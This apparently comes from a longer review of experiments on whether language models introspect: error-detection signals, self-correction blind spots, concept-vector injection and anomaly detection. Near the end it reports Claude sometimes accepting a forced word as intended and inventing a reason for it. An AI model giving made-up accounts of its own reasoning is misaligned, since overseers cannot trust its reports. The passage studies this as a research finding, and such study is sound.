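The first three rows show that the verdict is largely determined at the line break, before the model has processed the request to check its answer. The last three concern wrong answers that the model later changed. Kumaran and colleagues conclude from these that the model has an internal signal of whether it knows enough to correct itself, and that this signal isn't reflected in any of its reports. The signal is weak on trivia. The Gemma result is based on 856 answers, about a third of which the model corrected.

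Gemma's overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt. The researchers attribute successful corrections to a separate evaluation because Gemma had no earlier reasoning to revisit. However, the first prompt forbade reasoning and the last prompt did not, and the second answers were often long and included reasoning. Part of the improvement may come from Gemma reasoning through the question for the first time.

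To test whether the signal causes error detection, the team replaced the answer's tokens with averages on 1,000 trials. Gemma's sensitivity to errors (*d*′) fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss, but noising the line break alone had no effect. At layer 27, noising the answer's last token reduced *d*′ to 0.82, and noising both tokens reduced it to 0.31. So the line break is sufficient for much of Gemma's error detection but not necessary, because the end of the answer carries the same information.

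Qwen showed the same arrangement, except that its *d*′ fell only from 1.44 to 0.83 when the researchers blanked out its answers. More than half of its apparent ability to detect errors remained with no answer to evaluate. Kumaran and colleagues think Qwen estimated the difficulty from the question alone, which would make much of its self-checking a response to object-level cues.

### A check on the text or on the model?

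Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the separate evaluation measures how well an answer fits its question. They compare it to recognition memory, since a person who cannot recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. The comparison is apt, but it weakens the case for metacognition. Someone who recognises that "Sydney" is the wrong answer for the capital of Australia is thinking about Australia, whether the suggestion was her own or came from elsewhere.

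The evaluation in Gemma could likewise represent only a question, an answer and how well they match. It would then be second-order as a computation, because it is separate from the process that chose the answer, but first-order in content, because it wouldn't represent the model or its thinking. The evaluator that rejected "Westphalia" as a year was an extreme case.

The design of the experiments makes this a natural reading. The researchers fed Gemma's answers back to it as text instead of having it rate them as it produced them, on the grounds that a model computes the same hidden states whether it writes a passage or reads it. If so, the state at the line break contains no separate record of who wrote the answer, and Gemma would have given the same evaluation if another model had produced the same text in the same prompt.

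The error-detection study also tested Gemma on wrong answers written by GPT-4o, three for each of 1,929 questions. The prompt called each one "the candidate's answer". Gemma approved 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those from an unrelated subject, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. This gap doesn't show a bias towards its own answers, because its own errors are by selection ones it tends to judge correct. A probe trained only on Gemma's own answers also predicted its verdicts on GPT-4o's clearly wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.84, so what the probe detects isn't specific to Gemma's own answers.

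The researchers ruled out some shallow cues. A classifier that used the words and lengths of the question and answer predicted Gemma's verdicts with an AUROC of only 0.564. But those features don't capture factual errors, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. A better control would be to predict Gemma's verdicts from another language model's hidden states for the same text, which could show whether any well-informed reader would reach the same verdict.

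The signal in Gemma 4 predicts the model's behavior better than it predicts what is true. A defender of the second-order reading might suggest that the signal is about the model's own readiness to stand by its answer, but a state can predict a choice by causing it, without being about the choice. For example, thirst predicts drinking, but a thirsty animal need not represent its own tendency to drink.

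A model could also do something closer to self-evaluation. As it reads an answer, it predicts what comes next at each token, and its processing of later tokens can use those predictions. At the line break, it could therefore compare "Uranus" in the text with its own earlier prediction, "Neptune". The result would depend on the model's own knowledge, so another model might get a different one. Even so, the model would only need to represent that Neptune is the likely answer and that the text gives a different one.

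### The same answer attributed to someone else

If a model evaluates only the text of an answer, it shouldn't matter whose answer the prompt says it is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this prediction in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice from a fictitious second model and then gave a final answer. The prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

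Gemma changed its answer on 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden but on only 13.1% when it was visible. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model, the two rates were nearly the same, at 33.2% and 31.3%. The influence of a visible answer therefore depended on whether it appeared to be Gemma's own, which an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question cannot explain alone.

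This is evidence that the model distinguishes "my answer" from "another model's answer", but the prompt stated whose answer it was. People tend to defend what they have already said, and a model trained on their writing could learn to do the same when a text presents an answer as the model's own. The model also became more reluctant to change answers in general, without getting better at judging which were right. The experiment measured choices and answer probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the signal stored at the line break changed with the attribution.

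*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often corrected errors in text from an outside source but left the same errors alone in their own output. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. Among commercial models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports the same average for 14 open models and found that adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

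The large effect of a single word suggests that the models could recognise the errors all along. *Self-Correction Bench* attributes the problem to training data with too few examples of writers correcting themselves. A model partway through its own answer tends to continue without correcting itself, as most text does, whereas a model given somebody else's answer tends to review it. This difference comes from the kind of text that usually follows in each case, and doesn't require the model to represent the error as its own.

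A more decisive experiment would make the label predict accuracy. Suppose researchers train a model on a long record of results in which its own dates for medieval battles are mostly wrong and another model's are mostly right, while the reverse holds for chemistry answers. They then show it the same answer twice, attributed once to itself and once to the other model, and record the hidden state at the line break. If the state reflects only how well the answer fits the question, the attribution will make no difference. If the model has merely learned to favor its own answers, its confidence will be higher in both subjects when answers are labeled "your answer". If that label lowers its confidence in battle dates and raises its confidence in chemistry answers, the signal must combine the text with information about who answered and how reliable they are on that subject, and would therefore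 partly represent the model's own performance.

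## Whether models detect changes made to their internal states

In most of the experiments so far, a model could have judged its own performance partly from the text it was given. Researchers can rule this out by using the same text on altered and unaltered trials and changing only the hidden states. If the model then reports the change correctly, the text can't explain its success.

Researchers can insert a representation directly into a language model's internal states and ask the model whether it notices a change. Neither was possible in the classic animal experiments. Hampton changed what a monkey remembered by lengthening the delay or leaving out the sample, but the monkey could perceive both changes.

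### Labels computed from hidden states

The first experiment comes close to this design but doesn't quite reach it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed the idea of neurofeedback, in which a person sees a score computed from their own brain activity and tries to change it. They ran a model on sentences about moral and immoral behaviour and averaged its hidden states over each sentence to get a vector *h*. They then chose a direction *w* and labelled each sentence

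1 if *w* · *h* > *θ*, and 0 otherwise,

where *θ* is the median, so that guessing is right half the time. The prompt showed the model up to 256 labelled sentences and described the label as a score of its brain's activation. The model then had to label a new sentence.

Llama 3.1 8B did best when *w* was the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences. The other directions were principal components, which are ranked by how much the hidden states vary along them. Llama did better on the high-ranking components than on the low-ranking ones, but on all of them it did much worse than a simple classifier with direct access to the hidden states.

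Ji-An and colleagues also told models to imitate one of the labels. When a model could write its own sentence, its hidden states moved in the requested direction. When the researchers supplied the sentence, so that only the hidden states could change, the effect was similar but much smaller. They conclude that models can monitor and control a small part of their internal activity.

A simpler explanation of the labelling results is that the models predict the labels from the sentences themselves. The hidden states depend on the sentence, so a label computed from them is also a fact about the sentence, even if an obscure one. For the moral direction, a model only has to learn that sentences about good behaviour get a 1. Singh and colleagues found that a classifier with access only to the input predicted the labels about as well as the models did. When they changed the labels so that the meaning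 of the sentences no longer helped, the models performed almost at chance.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) made the labelling task a true fixed-input test by keeping the text constant and inserting a hidden state that encoded the opposite belief. The models' reports tended to change with the hidden state, so they did not depend on the text alone. However, a film-review classifier's verdicts would also change after such an insertion, so the result doesn't show that the reports are about the hidden state.

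The input-only classifier doesn't explain how models shifted their hidden states while the sentence stayed the same. But a model that has to imitate moral sentences may be preparing to write one, which would affect its hidden states even if the researchers supply a different sentence. Control also doesn't require self-representation, as the example of searching for a friend's red coat showed.

### Injecting a concept

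Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, altered models' hidden states directly and asked the models whether they noticed. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded a Claude model's hidden state just before it answered "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. He added the vector at one layer while the model processed the question and wrote its reply.

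A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models tested but now well behind current ones, succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. The models usually missed weak injections. Strong injections overwhelmed them, and after a strong injection of "dust", one described a speck of dust as though it could see it.

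Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and this dependence must not run through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent its state as such, rather than merely translate an impulse into words. He says his experiments offer only indirect evidence for this last condition, the one that separates first-order from second-order explanations.

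### Naming the concept without noticing it

Injecting a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to talk about bread. When asked what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with the word that is now most probable. It would give the right answer without representing its own state. Lindsey therefore puts more weight on the claim of detection, because a tendency to say "bread" would not explain why the model says "yes" when asked whether it detects a change.

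The model might still say "yes" because that lets it mention bread. To test this, Lindsey told Opus 4.1 to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention bread either way. It still detected 18% of injections.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts at various layers of two large open models and tested whether the models could detect the injections and name the concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B detected 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 32%, but neither named more than 14% correctly. Neither model raised a false alarm, although there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. When the injection stopped before Qwen began its reply, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in the middle or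 later layers. Much of Qwen's success at naming concepts therefore came from the injection directly influencing its output during the reply.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the vector even earlier, before asking the model about the injection. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an opening exchange, so when the question came, the model could use only what remained in its stored states. When the prompt included a document on how models might introspect, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Without the document, the injection raised it only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

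In another test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. An inclination to say "truth" doesn't by itself make the model more likely to choose the digit next to "truth". Perfect identification would give 3.17 bits of information about the concept, and a layer near the end of the network reached 1.66 bits under the best of 24 prompts. It nearly always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

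Pearson-Vogel and colleagues explain this result in first-order terms: the injected representation persists, and later processing reads it. If "truth" is already active, it may stand out from the list, as a word does to someone who has just been thinking about it. They also report that the model identified concepts best under a prompt where its yes-or-no detection was no better than chance, and that none of their results requires a process that represents the earlier state as a state.

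### A general push towards "yes"

Injection might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no, and Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often.

In smaller models this rival explanation does much better. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, measured how much an injection changes the balance between the two answers:

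Δ = [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] with injection − [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] without it.

If a model detects injections, Δ should be large for a question about injected thoughts and close to zero for an unrelated question, "Can humans breathe underwater?" Across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength in Llama 3.1 8B, a general shift towards "yes" fully accounted for the effect on the question about injected thoughts.

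Measuring logits matters because probabilities can hide such a bias. Suppose an injection adds 3 to the difference between the two logits on every question. A 1% chance of "yes" rises to 17%, but a 0.001% chance rises only to 0.02%. A researcher who looked at percentages might conclude that the injection affected only the first question. Questions with obvious answers are therefore weak controls if the researcher compares only how often the model says "yes".

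This weakens one of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' controls, in which answers to obvious questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers to questions that often mislead people, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than answers to the question about injection. Results from Lederman and Mahowald's larger models are better evidence against a uniform bias. In the middle layers, injection often made the ratio of "yes" to "no" 10 to 1,000 times higher on the question about injected thoughts, even on trials where the model went on to answer "no". On ordinary questions whose correct answer is "no", injection lowered the ratio.

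A narrower bias, towards agreeing with strange claims in a conversation about injected thoughts, is harder to rule out. On 29% of trials at one of the settings that favoured detection, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting, it claimed to detect its own injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had itself. A tendency to agree therefore does not fully explain detection in the large models, but it accounts for much of it at some layers.

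### Detecting an anomaly and guessing the rest

A model might detect only that something is unusual and then guess what it is. The wrong guesses fit this explanation well. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's replies, while correct names could take more than 40 words, possibly because the injected concept took time to displace the default guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models have a genuine internal signal that something is unusual, but that this signal carries little information about the injected concept.

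Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced such a signal through Gemma 3 27B. They divided the network's activity into features, each of which responds to a particular pattern. Soon after the injection, a very large number of features respond weakly to different kinds of disturbance. Together they suppress a much smaller set of later "gate" features, which normally make the model more likely to answer "no". When the researchers returned the gates to their undisturbed activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

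The default "no" comes from later training. The version of Gemma without that training claimed to detect something on about 42% of trials, whether or not there was an injection. Macar and colleagues also removed a direction involved in refusing requests from the finished model, at a lower injection strength. The detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. Failure to report an injection is therefore poor evidence that the model has no internal signal of it.

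The signal depends on more than the size of the disturbance. In Lindsey's experiment, random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 detected any, and even then it detected only 9 out of 100. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that random noise of the same size as concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. These results count against the simple rule that Singh and colleagues described, in which a model reports tampering whenever the size of a hidden state passes a limit. But Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, points out that two vectors of equal size can disturb a computation by different amounts. If random noise has less effect on later layers, a detector of large disturbances would miss it too. Ferrara therefore matches random controls by their effect on the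 computation.

### Whether the anomaly is in the model or in the text

Singh and colleagues found that models cannot reliably tell an altered hidden state from altered input. They conclude that the earlier successes probably reflect a general ability to detect anomalies, which need not be specific to internal states.

This kind of test should compare a model's score with that of an anomaly detector that can't identify the source of a change, rather than with chance. Suppose a model has to report whether the experimenter changed the text, the hidden states or nothing, and each happens on a third of trials. Guessing would be right on one-third of trials. A perfect anomaly detector that can't identify the source would be right on two-thirds, because it would get every unchanged trial right and, by guessing, half of the changed ones on average. To show that it can identify the source, the model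 has to score above two-thirds or distinguish the two kinds of change.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, as long as the report depends on the internal change through an internal route and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add that altered text also alters hidden states, so a model could have access to its states and still be confused about the source of the change. Both points are fair if introspection means access to internal information. But if a model's signal is the same for odd text and for an altered state, it may represent only that something doesn't fit the context, just as a reader can notice that a word is out of place without thinking about her own reading.

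The signal's probable origin supports this interpretation. The argument that an entropy signal could represent a model's uncertainty assumed that training had produced that signal because it varied with the model's own state. As Lindsey notes, models never encounter injected concepts in training, so whatever detects them must have developed for another purpose. Macar and colleagues found that some features feeding the gates respond to interjections and abrupt transitions in text. A mechanism for detecting such breaks could also respond to injected concepts, even if its function is not to monitor the model.

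### Checking an output against an earlier state

Users can sometimes write part of a model's reply, and a model that recognised this could avoid defending words it didn't choose. In another experiment, Lindsey tested whether Claude could tell when a word wasn't its own choice. He showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread while Claude was processing the original sentence, Claude more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it.

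The conversation's text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the model's earlier hidden states. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the forced reply, so general agreeableness is an unlikely explanation. The signal's origin is also not a problem here, because a model could benefit in training from comparing its output with what it had been about to say.

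Lindsey interprets the result as the model checking its earlier intentions. But the injection may instead make bread seem relevant to the original sentence, so that the forced reply no longer seems out of place, which would be a first-order explanation. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, which shows that the injection had not overwritten the text, but a sentence can seem connected with bread without containing the word. A further experiment could help separate the accounts by attributing the forced reply to a second speaker and asking whether *that speaker* had meant to say it. If the injection only makes "bread" seem to fit, it should make the model more willing to accept the reply as intended by about the same amount for either speaker. If the model is checking its own earlier intention, the effect should be much larger when the reply is its own.
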